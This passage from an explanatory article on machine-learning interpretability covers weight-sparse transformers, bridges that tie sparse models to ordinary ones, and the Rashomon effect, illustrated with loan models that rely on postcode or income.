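However, the researchers studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day to analyse. Circuits for harder tasks still contain neurons with several roles. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* extended the work to single weights and reported that a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

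The main obstacle is compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond at every layer through simple translations called bridges. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. With a bridge, the sparse model is again a surrogate, but it has to match the original at every layer as well as in its answers. Two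 hand-picked examples are too few to show how often the two models work in the same way.

### Many models, different reasons

Suppose that a bank trains two networks on the same past loans, in a region where income and postcode nearly always match. One network learns to use postcode and the other learns to use income, and they are equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now call the models whose loss is close to the best the Rashomon set:

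{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + t}

where L is the loss, f* is the best model and t is a small tolerance.

Even a perfect post-hoc explanation describes only one of the many models that could fit the data about equally well, a problem known as the Rashomon effect. A network may refuse an applicant a loan because of their postcode, when another training run would have produced a network that refused it because of their income. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which models of nearly equal accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs. They also cite evidence that advice based on one model's counterfactuals can fail for another equally accurate model.

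Readable models have the same problem. The bank could train two short decision trees, one that splits on postcode and one that splits on income. An applicant could read exactly how the chosen tree reached its decision, but the choice between the trees might still be arbitrary, and neither would prove what makes people repay their loans. But readable models let the bank see which tree uses postcode and reject it.

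Rudin argues for readable models on the grounds that if a very large number of models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. This is a good reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and no one has found a simple model that matches a large language model.

Madsen and colleagues argue that their approach reduces the problem because they fix the list of concepts before training and use it in every training run. But two runs could use the same list and still attribute the same sentence to different concepts. Researchers could check for this by training several copies of a model and comparing their explanations. This would take a lot of compute for Steerling-8B, whose main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, but much less for the small models in the scaling study.
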